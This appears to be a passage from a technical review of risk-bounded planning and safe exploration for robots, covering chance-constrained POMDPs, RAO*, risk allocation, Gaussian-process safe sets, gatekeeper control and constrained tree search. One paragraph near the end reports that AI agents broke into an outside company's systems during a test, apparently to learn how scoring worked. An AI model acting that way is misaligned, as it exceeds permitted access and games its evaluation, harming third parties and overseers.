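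For other costs, a plan can satisfy a limit on the average and still fail often. Suppose that half of a drone's flights use 60% of its battery and the other half would need 120%. Average consumption is 90%, which satisfies an expected-cost constraint set at one full battery, but half the flights run out of power. A chance constraint on running out of power would reject this plan. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about rewards in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*. A 1% chance of 10,000 points has a higher average than a 99% chance of 100 points, although many people would prefer the second.

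The model also needs to end the run at the first failure. Otherwise, a robot that falls off the ledge and stays at the bottom for three steps may incur the cost three times. A 2% chance of a fall then adds 0.06 to the expected cost instead of 0.02, and the planner overestimates the risk of the look by a factor of three.

When a run has no fixed end, planners usually discount rewards and costs, multiplying those at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. This expresses a preference for early success, but it also makes late failures count for less. With γ = 0.95, a failure at step 20 has a discounted cost of 0.36 instead of 1, so a limit of 0.05 would permit a 14% chance of failure at that step. A discounted limit therefore favours plans that put off danger, even though a robot that has to localise often needs to face it early.

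### Choosing between policies at random

At Δ = 0.05, the two-look policy leaves part of the limit unused, and the one-look policy exceeds it. A robot can use the rest of the limit by choosing between them at random. If it takes one look with probability q and two looks otherwise, its execution risk is about 0.042 + 0.027q, which reaches 0.05 when q = 0.296. The probability of success then rises from 0.867 to 0.867 + 0.296 × 0.064, or about 0.886.

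Kim and colleagues show that randomising can also help when the agent never learns anything from its observations. Their agent starts in a state where it can take a certain action once, earning 1 point at a cost of 1. Each time it waits, it has a 10% chance of moving, without knowing it, to a state where the action costs the same but earns nothing. The expected discounted cost must not exceed 0.95, with γ = 0.9. An agent that cannot randomise has to wait one step, because acting immediately would cost 1. Waiting reduces the discounted cost to 0.9 and the expected discounted reward to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that acts immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never acts, has an expected reward of 0.95. The example also shows that, under a discounted limit, delaying an action can make it permissible without making it safer.

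Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomised one. Even so, there is a good argument against randomising. With a 3% chance of a fall on each trip, a planner could meet the 5% limit by sending the robot out on the two-look policy in 81% of runs and keeping it at home in the rest. Every robot that went out would still face a 6.1% risk. This may be acceptable to the owner of a large fleet, who cares about the total number of losses, but it does little to reassure someone with a single irreplaceable vehicle. Khonji and colleagues add that users rarely trust random decisions in safety-critical systems.

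To compute randomised policies for larger problems, Kim and colleagues plan for a sample of beliefs and record with each belief how much cost the agent may still incur. They call this amount the admissible cost d and update it after each action:

dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ

At each sampled pair of belief and admissible cost, a linear program finds the best mixture of plans. With one constraint, the mixture never needs more than two plans. On the monitoring problem, the exact methods could not plan more than six steps ahead, while the sampling method, using 500 pairs, planned more than ten steps ahead without difficulty.

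Kim and colleagues also tested their method on a program that sells airline tickets by telephone and mishears the customer with probability 0.2. The model has 1,945 states. Each question takes time, and the constraint limits the probability of issuing a ticket for the wrong journey. When they tightened the limit, the program asked more questions before it issued the ticket, though no question in this problem is dangerous. The method does not guarantee that the limit is met, because it estimates costs only from the sampled beliefs and can underestimate them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using an upper bound on the cost where violations would be serious.

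### Dividing the limit among the steps

Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams approached the problem from the planning of vehicle paths. It is often hard to calculate the exact probability that a vehicle will hit something anywhere along its path. The union bound gives a simpler condition:

Pr[failure at step 1 or 2 or … or T] ≤ Σₜ Pr[failure at step t]

If each step t is allowed a failure probability of at most δₜ, and these allowances add up to no more than Δ, a plan that keeps every step within its allowance also keeps the probability of failure over the whole run within Δ. Choosing the allowances is called risk allocation.

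The simplest choice is to give every step the same allowance. The two-look policy has three steps that can fail, so each gets 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.0167.

| Step | Even allowance | Risk under the two-look policy |
|---|---|---|
| First trip past the ledge | 0.0167 | 0.0200 |
| Second trip past the ledge | 0.0167 | 0.0196 |
| Turn, if the readings agree | 0.0167 | 0.0024 |
| Total | 0.0500 | 0.0420 |

The risks in the table are probabilities calculated before the run starts. The robot makes the second trip only if it survives the first, so the second trip's risk is 0.98 × 0.02.

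Under the even split, the robot cannot take the first look, so it waits forever, even though a policy that meets the overall limit exists. The split reserves a third of the limit for the turn, which needs hardly any of it once the robot has localised, and leaves too little for the looks that make the turn safe. Allocating 0.02 to the first look, 0.0196 to the second and 0.0024 to the turn permits the whole policy and leaves 0.008 unused. Any allocation that lets the robot look twice must give the two looks at least 0.0396 in total, which is 79% of the limit.

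A planner can improve the even split gradually by moving unused allowance to the steps that have reached their limit and solving the problem again. This can work well when small increases in allowance bring small improvements in the plan. On the ledge, the waiting robot uses none of its allowances, so no step has reached its limit and the planner has no basis for choosing which allowance to raise. Raising only the first allowance to 0.02 would not help either. The robot could then look once, but the remaining 0.03 would not cover an immediate turn, which needs 0.049. The first look is worthwhile only if the later steps also have the right allowances, so the planner has to choose the allocation and the policy together.

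*Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans*, a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured the benefit of moving risk between parts of a plan. Its scheduler reallocated risk when it discovered conflicts between requirements, and solved an additional 10% of the benchmark scenarios compared with a uniform allocation. The thesis is about scheduling rather than localisation, so this figure is weak evidence of how often an even split would immobilise a lost robot, but it does show that an even split has disadvantages in problems other than the ledge.

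The union bound can also greatly overstate the risk for a robot that is unsure of its position. Suppose a robot has to drive beside a wall for 100 steps, and there is a 1% chance that its position estimate is so wrong that its path would touch the wall at every step. Adding the risks of the separate steps gives 100%, but the true probability of a collision is 1%. If each step instead had an independent 1% risk, the probability of a collision would be 63%. A planner that uses the bound would calculate 100% in both cases and reject the route.

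### Charging risk as the robot takes it

Santana and colleagues replaced the bound with an exact calculation that follows the policy through every possible observation. If we charge each failure to the action that causes it, the rule for combining present and later risk gives the execution risk from belief b as

er(b) = r + (1 − r) · Σₒ Pr(o | b, a, survival) · er(bₒ)

where a is the action that the policy prescribes, r is the probability that this action causes a failure, and bₒ is the belief after the robot has survived it and observed o. The same formula then applies to each bₒ, and the calculation continues until the run ends.

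The beliefs in this formula are conditional on survival. After predicting where an action may lead, the planner removes the failure states, divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − r and applies Bayes' rule to the observation. Khonji and colleagues, who use the same calculation, call the results the safe prior and the safe posterior. They justify conditioning on survival by assuming that a robot cannot act after a failure, so a robot that is choosing another action must have survived.

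A robot can therefore learn about its position by surviving. If a trip past the ledge were fatal 4% of the time from A and never from B, the overall chance of a fall would still be 2%. But a robot that survived would lower its probability of having started at A from 0.5 to 0.48 / 0.98, or about 0.49, before it read the landmark. The effect is much larger beside the wall. A robot that survives the first step there can rule out the position errors that would have caused a collision, so the next 99 steps add no risk and the correct total is 1%.

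The formula also gives the remaining risk budget. If the execution risk must not exceed Δ, rearranging it gives

Σₒ Pr(o | b, a, survival) · er(bₒ) ≤ (Δ − r) / (1 − r)

After the first trip past the ledge, the right-hand side is (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.0306. This is slightly more than the 0.03 that subtraction alone would leave, because the robot will need the remaining budget only if it survives. The update has the same form as Kim and colleagues' update for admissible cost, with the probability of survival in place of the discount factor.

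With a risk budget of 0.0306 left, the robot cannot turn immediately, because turning carries a risk of 0.05. It can look again and turn only if the readings agree, which carries a total risk of 0.022. If it survives the second trip, its budget is (0.0306 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.0108, and the rest of the policy needs only 0.0025. This accounting holds as long as nobody resets the limit to 0.05 when the robot replans. If the robot may randomise, it can do so after the first look, because both policies it mixes begin with a look. It then turns immediately with the same probability as before, 0.296, and its average remaining risk is exactly 0.0306.

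The inequality limits an average over observations, so a planner can give one observation more of the budget than another. The ledge robot's first reading indicates A or B with equal probability. If the robot stopped whenever it read B, it could accept a risk of 0.0306 / 0.5 = 0.061 after reading A, which is enough for an immediate turn. But it would then succeed in only 47% of runs. If it looked again after reading B, that branch would use 0.0224 and leave 0.061 − 0.022 = 0.039 for the other branch, which is too little for an immediate turn. In general, the limit for one observation depends on the risk that the policy takes after all the others:

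Δₒ = [(Δ − r) / (1 − r) − Σ Pr(o′ | b, a, survival) · er(bₒ′)] / Pr(o | b, a, survival)

where the sum runs over the other possible observations o′.

With a slightly higher overall limit of 0.056, the robot could turn immediately after reading A and look again after reading B. Its execution risk would be 0.0555 and it would succeed with probability 0.899. Since the two readings are equally likely, this deterministic policy chooses between turning and looking again with the same probabilities as a fair coin.

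### Cutting branches that cannot be safe

RAO\*, the planner of Santana and colleagues, uses these limits to avoid examining every policy. It belongs to a family of search methods that grow a graph step by step from the starting belief. An action leads from one belief to several others, one for each possible observation. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how the search uses an estimate of future reward to find promising actions and an estimate of future risk to remove branches that would break the chance constraint.

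The risk estimate must be admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true risk of continuing. If the estimate for a branch is over the limit, the planner can therefore cut that branch without losing a permitted policy. At the start of the ledge problem, RAO\* can cut both turns immediately because each has a risk of 0.5. It keeps the look, whose immediate risk is 0.02, and uses what remains of the risk limit to constrain the beliefs that follow.

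A simple admissible estimate counts only the immediate risk and treats everything afterwards as safe. After a first reading of A, the planner would at first keep an immediate turn, because it would assume no risk in the branch where the robot reads B. Once the search found that the robot should look again in that branch, the limit after reading A would fall from 0.061 to 0.039, and the planner would prune the turn. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) criticises RAO\* for this, because its pruning test is necessary but not sufficient for a branch to be safe, so an action that breaks the limit may pass.

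Stopping the search early is therefore risky. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, chance first sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. In one, failure is certain. In the other, the agent can choose between a safe action and one that fails half the time. The limit on the total risk is 2/3. If the search has not yet explored the state where failure is certain, and the estimate assigns that state no risk, the dangerous action appears to have a total risk of 1/4. Its true total is 3/4, which breaks the limit, while the safe action would have kept the risk at 1/2. RAO\* would correct the mistake if it ran to the end, but a robot with a fixed planning time might have to act before then.

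The quality of the estimates also largely determines how fast RAO\* runs. According to Ayton and Williams, it finds optimal deterministic policies rapidly, even for very large problems, when its estimates are good. In the worst case, it has to recompute the best policy each time it adds states to the graph, and it may end up listing every policy. Good estimates are hard to design for an environment that nobody knows well, so a robot sent to explore one is likely to have the weakest estimates when it most needs the planner.

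Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO\* on autonomous science agents and on the restoration of power supplies. Thiébaux and Cordier had proposed the power problem in *Supply Restoration in Power Distribution Systems* as a benchmark for planning under uncertainty. After a fault, the planner has to reconfigure the network to restore electricity to as many customers as possible. The sensors and switching equipment are unreliable, so the planner, like the lost robot, has to act without knowing for certain which areas are faulty.

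### Why exact planning stays small

The shared risk limit also makes the problem mathematically harder, and better software cannot remove this difficulty. For example, suppose a robot will look at a landmark and learn which of three equally likely rooms it is in. Each room contains a sample, which the robot can collect at some risk or leave alone.

| Room | Points for the sample | Risk of collecting it | Contribution to expected points | Contribution to execution risk |
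|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3% | 6 | 1% |
| 2 | 30 | 6% | 10 | 2% |
| 3 | 36 | 9% | 12 | 3% |

Because of the 5% limit on execution risk, the robot can't decide what to do in each room separately. Room 1 offers the most points per unit of risk, followed by room 2, but collecting only those two samples earns 16 points on average and leaves 2 percentage points of the limit unused. The best deterministic policy is to skip the sample in room 1 and collect the other two, which earns 22 points on average.

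This is the knapsack problem, in which a traveller has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. It is NP-hard. Khonji and colleagues show that any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a chance-constrained planning problem with two steps, even if the agent always knows its state. Chance-constrained planning is therefore NP-hard even with two steps, while an ordinary POMDP with a fixed number of steps can be solved in polynomial time.

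The problem is hard because the policy must be deterministic. A robot that could randomise would collect the samples in rooms 1 and 2 and, if it reached room 3, collect that sample two thirds of the time. This brings the risk to exactly 5% and earns 24 points. Finding such a policy requires only a linear program, so a designer who insists on a deterministic policy gets less reward and has a harder calculation to do.

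For designers who do insist, Khonji and colleagues found a good approximation. They list every possible sequence of actions and observations and calculate in advance how much each contributes to reward and to risk. Choosing a policy then means choosing a consistent set of sequences. Their algorithm rounds the rewards and records the lowest risk at which the robot can achieve each rounded total. The approximation can reduce the reward but never breaks the risk limit, which is the right priority for safety. The resulting policy earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible reward, for whatever ε the designer chooses.

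The number of sequences still grows very quickly with the number of steps. With 10 actions and 10 observations, there are about 100,000 for three steps and a billion for five. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of sequences and in 1/ε, so it is practical only if there are few sequences. If the number of steps can grow with the problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward, even for an ordinary POMDP, unless P = NP.

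RAO\* treats every action as a single step, even if one look takes ten seconds and another ten minutes. *Approximability and efficient algorithms for constrained fixed-horizon POMDPs with durative actions* (Khonji, 2023) later extended the constrained models to actions that take different amounts of time.

Khonji and colleagues also let a policy stop before the last step, because the most rewarding actions may use up the risk budget before then. An underwater glider, for example, can end its mission safely at any time by floating to the surface. They note that RAO\* can report that a problem has no solution even when a policy that lasts to the final step exists.

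They argue that short horizons are enough for many practical purposes, such as a self-driving car that plans less than ten seconds ahead. But a short horizon especially limits a robot that has to take its risk first. If the ledge robot's planner looked only two steps ahead, it could consider one look followed by a turn, but the 6.9% risk would exceed the 5% limit. The robot would stay where it was, because the policy that satisfies the limit takes three steps.

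## 2012 to 2026: exploring only where safety can be certified

With a 5% limit on execution risk, the robot by the ledge is allowed to look twice. A stricter designer would not let it risk a fall to gain information. The robot would then take an exploratory step only if the planner could certify beforehand that the step was safe and, usually, that the robot could get back afterwards. Most of these certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty. Even so, the planner discards every step it cannot certify and picks the most informative of the rest, without weighing danger against information.

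### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as the ability to return. Many exploration algorithms of the time sent a learning agent to the states it had visited least, and relied on ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo any mistake. This assumption fails for a skier who has gone down into a valley without a lift, or for a helicopter that has crashed.

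A guaranteed return would be too much to ask, because some unlikely sequence of events can nearly always break the machine. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let the user choose a safety level δ. Suppose an operator may recall the robot at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr[the robot gets home after a recall at time T] ≥ δ

The probability is an average over the recall time, the randomness in the robot's movements, and all the models of the environment that the robot considers possible. A single return policy has to work for all those models. In one of the paper's examples, two maps are equally likely, and the route home from one place differs between them. A robot that goes there certainly has a way home but won't know which route to take. The robot by the ledge has the same problem with its turn.

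Planning with the average of the possible models would also be a mistake. Suppose a door on the way home is equally likely to be always open or always jammed. A robot then has a 50% chance of getting through, however often it pushes. In the average model, each push has an independent 50% chance of opening the door, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get through eventually.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against defining safety by a list of safe states, because the danger of a state can depend on how often the robot visits it. A bridge that gives way on one crossing in a hundred may be acceptable for a single trip, but a robot that crosses it every day for a year has a 97% chance of falling.

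Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so the planner checks a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It uses the average model after all, but adds a negative correction for each action:

c(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s, a, s′) − p(s, a, s′))]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the unknown transition probability, and p is its average. The more the models disagree about an action, the larger the correction. In the example with two maps, suppose the wrong route leads to a dead end. Each route leads home with probability 1 on one map and 0 on the other, so the correction is −0.25 for "home" plus −0.25 for "dead end". The planner estimates the chance of returning as 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although it is 0.5. The estimate is never too high, so the planner never accepts a policy that isn't safe enough, though it may reject one that is.

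The guarantee weakens over a long run because the published algorithm replans after every step and treats the robot's current state as its new home. If each of ten moves independently had a 0.9 probability of being reversible, the robot would have a 35% chance of being able to retrace all ten.

### Enlarging the safe set from its edge

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) treats the danger of a state separately from whether the robot can get back from it. This avoids the large linear program that Moldovan and Abbeel solve at every step, and it brings back the list of safe states. The list works because only the surroundings are uncertain. The robot always knows its position and its moves are deterministic, so a place that is safe to cross once is safe to cross again.

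Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must be at least h. The robot can measure this value, with some noise, only by going there. To predict it elsewhere, the planner uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Given the readings so far, it supplies an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, and σ(s) is usually small near the readings and large far from them. The planner also assumes that r cannot change faster than some rate L. It certifies a new state s if the current safe set contains a state s′ for which

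l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) = μ(s′) − √β σ(s′) is a cautious estimate of the value at s′, and d is the distance between the two states. The new state then passes even if s′ is as bad as the readings plausibly allow and the ground gets worse as fast as it can on the way. The robot must also be able to reach s in one move from the safe set and return to the set through certified states.

*Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (Jiang, Qian and Liu, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to a legged robot on loose soil. The Mars rover Spirit got stuck in ground that looked harmless, because cameras cannot measure how firm the soil is below the surface. A legged robot can measure firmness by how far its feet sink under a given force, and use this to predict how much it will slip. High slip is dangerous, so the rule's signs are reversed. A new point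 passes if u + L · d ≤ h, where u is the highest plausible slip at a certified point. In the simulations, h is 0.5, L is 2 per metre, β is 3, and the points of the map are 10 centimetres apart.

These settings are enough to work through one expansion step. Suppose the robot has certified a point at the edge of its safe set, with an estimated slip of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then

u = 0.20 + √3 × 0.15 = 0.46

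and the certified radius around the point is (0.5 − 0.46) / 2 = 0.02 metres. This doesn't reach the next point on the map, so the safe set cannot grow. The robot now walks to the edge and takes a reading of 0.16. The sensor noise is only 0.01, so the new estimate is about 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and u falls to about 0.18. The radius grows to 0.16 metres, which covers all eight neighbouring points. A reading of 0.45 would have left the boundary where it was. Even a point with no slip at all can certify only the ground within 25 centimetres, so the robot has to advance in short steps and measure as it goes.

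The robot would waste time if it measured everywhere, so Turchetta and colleagues have it measure only at expanders, which are certified states where a good enough reading would certify at least one more state. The robot takes the shortest certified path to the most uncertain expander.

They tested the method in simulation on a real height map of Mars, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. Slopes above 30° could damage the rover, and they set the planner's threshold at 25°. In 525 rounds the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version that ignored expanders was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. A version without the return condition soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When the planner ignored the slope limit, the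 rover crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

The method comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state during the whole run and eventually finds all the ground it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. But the proof needs a very large safety margin:

β = 2B + 300 Iₜ log³(t/Δ)

Here B limits how irregular the safety function can be, and Iₜ is the most information that t readings could give about it. With Δ = 0.05, 100 readings and Iₜ as low as 1, the cautious estimate would have to lie more than 360 standard deviations below the mean. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which puts the estimate 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. If the model is right, the true value at any one state is lower than that about 8% of the time. They say this setting aims at safety in each round rather than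 over the whole run, because a guarantee for many steps makes the rover very cautious. They also had to tune the model's other settings to get both safety and good coverage, and a rover on new ground would have to take those settings from somewhere else.

Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing where to go next in simulation, using soil properties measured from an artificial lunar soil. A robot that headed straight for the goal got stuck in every run. One that stayed within the region it had certified as safe, but did not try to enlarge it, reached the goal in two of three runs on smoothly varying soil and in none on soil with abrupt changes. It tended to stall at the edge of that region. The two methods that also tried to enlarge the region succeeded every time. On the smooth soil, the one that alternated between exploring and heading for the goal took 209 seconds on average,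 while the other took 112. The faster method multiplies a score for expected expansion by a score for a short route, so it explores mainly where this also helps it reach the goal.

These success rates are rough because each environment had only three runs, and nobody has yet tried the system on a real robot. Jiang and colleagues also chose L from the true slip gradients of the simulated ground, which a robot on the Moon would not know. If L is too low, the planner may certify unsafe ground, and if it is too high, the safe set may stop growing.

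### A safe path behind every informative one

Whether a fast vehicle can stop or turn in time also depends on its speed and direction, so certifying a patch of ground is not enough. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) certifies whole trajectories instead. The paper addresses Feldbaum's problem of dual control, using a quadrotor whose state is known exactly but whose aerodynamic drag is not.

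The planner first computes a backup trajectory to the goal. It then draws a tube around the backup, wide enough to contain the quadrotor for every drag value still possible and every disturbance up to a known size. If the whole tube is clear of obstacles, the backup is safe. The planner then computes informative detours of different lengths, with manoeuvres that make the drag easier to estimate. Each detour must end by rejoining the backup, and the planner draws a tube around it too. It rejects any detour whose tube is unsafe or that would take the mission over budget. It chooses the remaining detour with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, discounted for length. The discount favours information that arrives early, when more of the mission remains to benefit from it. If no detour passes, the quadrotor follows the backup.

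In two simulated missions, the budget allowed a total cost of 110% of that of a cautious flight without learning. The actual costs were 82.5% and 81.3%. Once the quadrotor knew its drag better, it could plan with narrower tubes and fly more directly, which saved more than the exploration added. In one mission it flew along a narrow corridor, where the planner had to reject many of the detours as unsafe. There the range of possible values shrank by 89% for one drag coefficient but only 34% for the other.

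These tests did not separate the benefit of deliberate exploration from that of learning on the way. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*. In their extended version, Dual-gatekeeper, the budget covers only the extra cost of exploring. They tested it on three quadrotor flights and on a simulated racing car with unknown tyre grip.

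| Time to finish, in seconds | No learning | Learning on the way | Information as a weighted reward | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, course 1 | 18.68 | 10.78 | 13.98 | 9.96 |
| Quadrotor, course 2 | 16.00 | 11.76 | 11.96 | 11.64 |
| Quadrotor, course 3 | 15.94 | 11.70 | 11.92 | 11.54 |
| Racing car, one lap | 244.85 | 77.10 | 77.90 | 76.40 |

Learning alone accounted for most of the improvement. Deliberate exploration saved another 8% on the first course and only about 1% on the others. When a weighted reward made information a permanent part of its objective, the racing car spent at least 71 seconds of its lap on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds with Dual-gatekeeper. It also finished later than a car that never explored on purpose.

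The budget limits predicted extra cost, not realised extra cost, which depends on the true drag or grip and on the disturbances. Naveed and colleagues note that limiting the realised cost would require further assumptions. The experiments hardly tested the budget, because the predicted extra cost never exceeded about 8% of the allowance. The budget covers only time and effort, so taking a detour does not relax the safety requirements.

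On the quadrotor, the safety certificate covers every drag value and disturbance within the assumed bounds. The racing car's only backup is a slow drive along the centre line, so its certificate is statistical. The planner simulates each candidate 1,000 times with random grip and disturbances, and each simulation ends with the car switching to this backup. The planner calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure and accepts the candidate if the bound is below a chosen tolerance.

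In one test, 22 of the 1,000 simulations failed, which gave an upper bound of 4.1% on the probability of failure. The candidate passed at a tolerance of 5%, and the car then exceeded its limit on tyre force. Another candidate, with a bound of 9.4%, passed at a tolerance of 10%, and the car again exceeded the limit. At 1%, the planner accepted only a candidate with no failed simulations, and the car stayed within its limits for the eight seconds of the test. A few runs cannot establish a failure rate, but the violations probably occurred because the car had less grip than in almost all the simulations. The planner had narrowed the grip coefficient to between 0.45 and 0.58 and drew its simulations evenly from that range, while the true value was 0.45.

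This certificate also covers only one round of planning. If each round had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in twenty rounds would be 64%.

In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) use a different rule, under which the robot explores only if it has no route to the goal that keeps the required distances from objects. These distances depend on the kind of object, such as one metre from a tree and three from a car, but the robot sometimes misidentifies objects. To set a probability cut-off, the planner tests the mapping software in environments where the correct labels are known and measures how large its worst errors usually are. In a new environment, it keeps every label whose probability is above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 20%, and the software gives a cell a 70% probability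 of being a tree, 25% of being a car and 5% of being empty, the planner keeps "tree" and "car" and stays three metres away. The robot keeps the same distances while exploring. Requiring a higher success rate makes the planner keep more labels, which rules out more routes and makes exploration necessary more often.

### When no informative step is safe

All these methods need somewhere safe to begin. Turchetta and colleagues consider the task hopeless without a safe starting set. Jiang and colleagues place their robot on verified ground and give it three initial readings, and Dual-gatekeeper reports failure and stops if it cannot find an initial safe backup. The starting set must also contain informative steps, or it will never grow.

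The planners of Sundarsingh and colleagues and both gatekeeper systems assume that the robot's position is known, which is not true when the robot is lost. A soil reading helps certify the surrounding ground only if the robot knows where it took the reading. Later planners apply the certificate to the robot's belief about its position instead, but the robot still has to find an action that is safe enough from every place it may plausibly be.

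By the ledge, every look risks a fall, and turning without looking is a guess. Unless the designer accepts a 2% risk to gain information, the planner can certify only waiting, and the robot never reaches its goal. More measurements would not help, because the planner already knows the risk and the fall is a matter of chance. With loose soil, by contrast, the robot does not yet know the danger but can discover it from the soil's edge.

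The result would change if the robot could see the landmark, even badly, from where it stands. Suppose each reading from there is right only 60% of the time, but carries no risk and has errors independent of the others. The robot could keep reading until one side was eight ahead, which would take about 37 readings on average. Its belief would then be 0.96, and it could turn with a 4% risk of failure. This is slightly safer than two looks from the ledge and succeeds in 96% of runs instead of 87%. A planner that allows no risk while gathering information, and at most 5% on the final turn, would find this policy. Refusing early risk therefore sacrifices little when the robot has a safe source of information, however poor, and time to use it.

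A learning agent may have neither a reliable model nor a safe starting set. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues named safe exploration as one of five practical research problems for such agents. Agents can also seek information dangerously when nobody has framed their task as a safe exploration problem. In its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI agents that had broken into an outside company's systems during a test. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. They were not weighing that information against any explicit risk limit.

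Waiting may well be the right decision for the robot by the ledge. If a fall would destroy it and the goal will still be there tomorrow, it loses nothing by staying where it is until an operator tells it its position. If there is a 90% chance that the operator will come, waiting succeeds more often than two looks and carries no risk. Even a 45% chance makes waiting slightly better if one failure cancels out ten successes. This argument depends on waiting being safe and help being likely, so it suits a rover parked on firm ground but not an underwater vehicle that becomes less certain of its position as it drifts.

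## 2018 to 2024: tree search that estimates risk while it plans

We can work out the execution risk of each policy by hand for the robot by the ledge, but a robot in a large building has far too many policies for that. An exact planner such as RAO\* can handle large problems only if it has good estimates to guide it. From 2018 onwards, several groups estimated risk by sampling. Their planners simulate thousands of runs before the robot moves and use the results to estimate how dangerous each action is. These estimates are poor at first and improve as the search continues, so the planner needs a rule for actions that look too dangerous after only a few simulated runs.

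### Simulated runs and the tree they build

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible futures from the robot's present belief. Moss and colleagues divide each round of the search into four steps. In the first, selection, the planner moves down the existing tree and chooses an action at each belief it passes. A common rule, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

Q(b, a) + c √(log N(b) / N(b, a))

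where Q(b, a) is the average reward of the simulated runs that took action a from belief b, N(b) is the number of runs that have reached b, N(b, a) is the number that then took a, and c controls how much effort goes into less-tested actions. Suppose 100 runs have started from the ledge robot's initial belief. Ninety of them looked first, and 80% of those reached the goal. Four turned left, and two of those reached it. With c = 1, the look scores 0.80 + 0.23 = 1.03 and the left turn scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57. The next run therefore turns left, because four runs are too few to dismiss it.

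In the expansion step, the planner applies the chosen action in the model and adds the resulting belief to the tree. In the simulation step, it estimates how well the robot would do from there, often with a rollout that follows a simple policy to the end of the run. In the backpropagation step, it uses the result to update the averages on the path back up the tree. The planner can stop after any number of rounds and take the action that looks best at the root.

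POMCP (Silver and Veness, 2010) searches in this way without computing beliefs inside the tree. As *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) explains, each simulated run starts by sampling one particle from the robot's current belief. A simulator then moves that particle and generates its observations, and the planner stores the results under the sequence of actions and observations so far. On the ledge, half the runs start at A and half at B. Of the runs in which the robot looks and reads A, about 95% started at A, so the particles collected at that point in the tree form the correct belief without the planner applying Bayes' rule.

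### A penalty weight that the search adjusts

A simple way to add a risk limit to this is to record the average cost of each action as well as its average reward, and bar every action whose average cost is over the limit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) built such a planner as a baseline in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* and found that it behaved almost at random. Early in the search, nearly every action appeared to break the limit, and when the planner had barred them all, it picked one at random.

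Such a rule works worst for actions that gather information, because their risk depends on later decisions that the search has not yet improved when it first tries them. On the ledge, if the rollouts turn at random after the first look, the estimated risk of looking is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. Under a 5% limit, the planner would bar the look at once, before the search had discovered that a second look and a careful turn bring the risk down to 4.2%.

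CC-POMCP, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, bars nothing. It goes back to the penalty, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, and adjusts λ while it searches:

λ ← λ + αₙ [Q_C(h₀, a) − ĉ]

Here Q_C(h₀, a) is the estimated average cost of the action that currently looks best at the root, ĉ is the limit on average cost, and αₙ is a step size. The weight λ rises when the current plan's estimated cost is above ĉ and falls when it is below. As *C-MCTS* (2023) points out, this method updates λ after every simulated run, instead of solving the whole problem for each λ before changing it.

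The adjustment works because the best λ minimises V(λ) + λĉ, where V(λ) is the highest value any policy can achieve with the penalised reward. Lee and colleagues prove that this function is convex in λ and made of straight pieces, so a planner that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For the ledge robot, one look is the best policy when λ is below 2.4. Its risk of 0.069 exceeds the limit of 0.05, so λ rises. Above 2.4 the best policy is two looks, with a risk of 0.042, so λ falls. With a step size of 10, a λ of 1 becomes 1.19 and a λ of 5 becomes 4.92. At 2.4 the two policies are equally good, and the function reaches its minimum of 0.867 + 2.4 × 0.008, or about 0.886. This equals the probability of success of the best random mixture of the two policies. When several actions tie, CC-POMCP solves a small linear program to find the mixture whose average risk just meets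 the limit.

The designer therefore no longer has to repeatedly solve the problem, measure the risk and change the penalty. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of a very long search, and the proof assumes that the planner discards its tree after each change of λ, which the published algorithm does not do.

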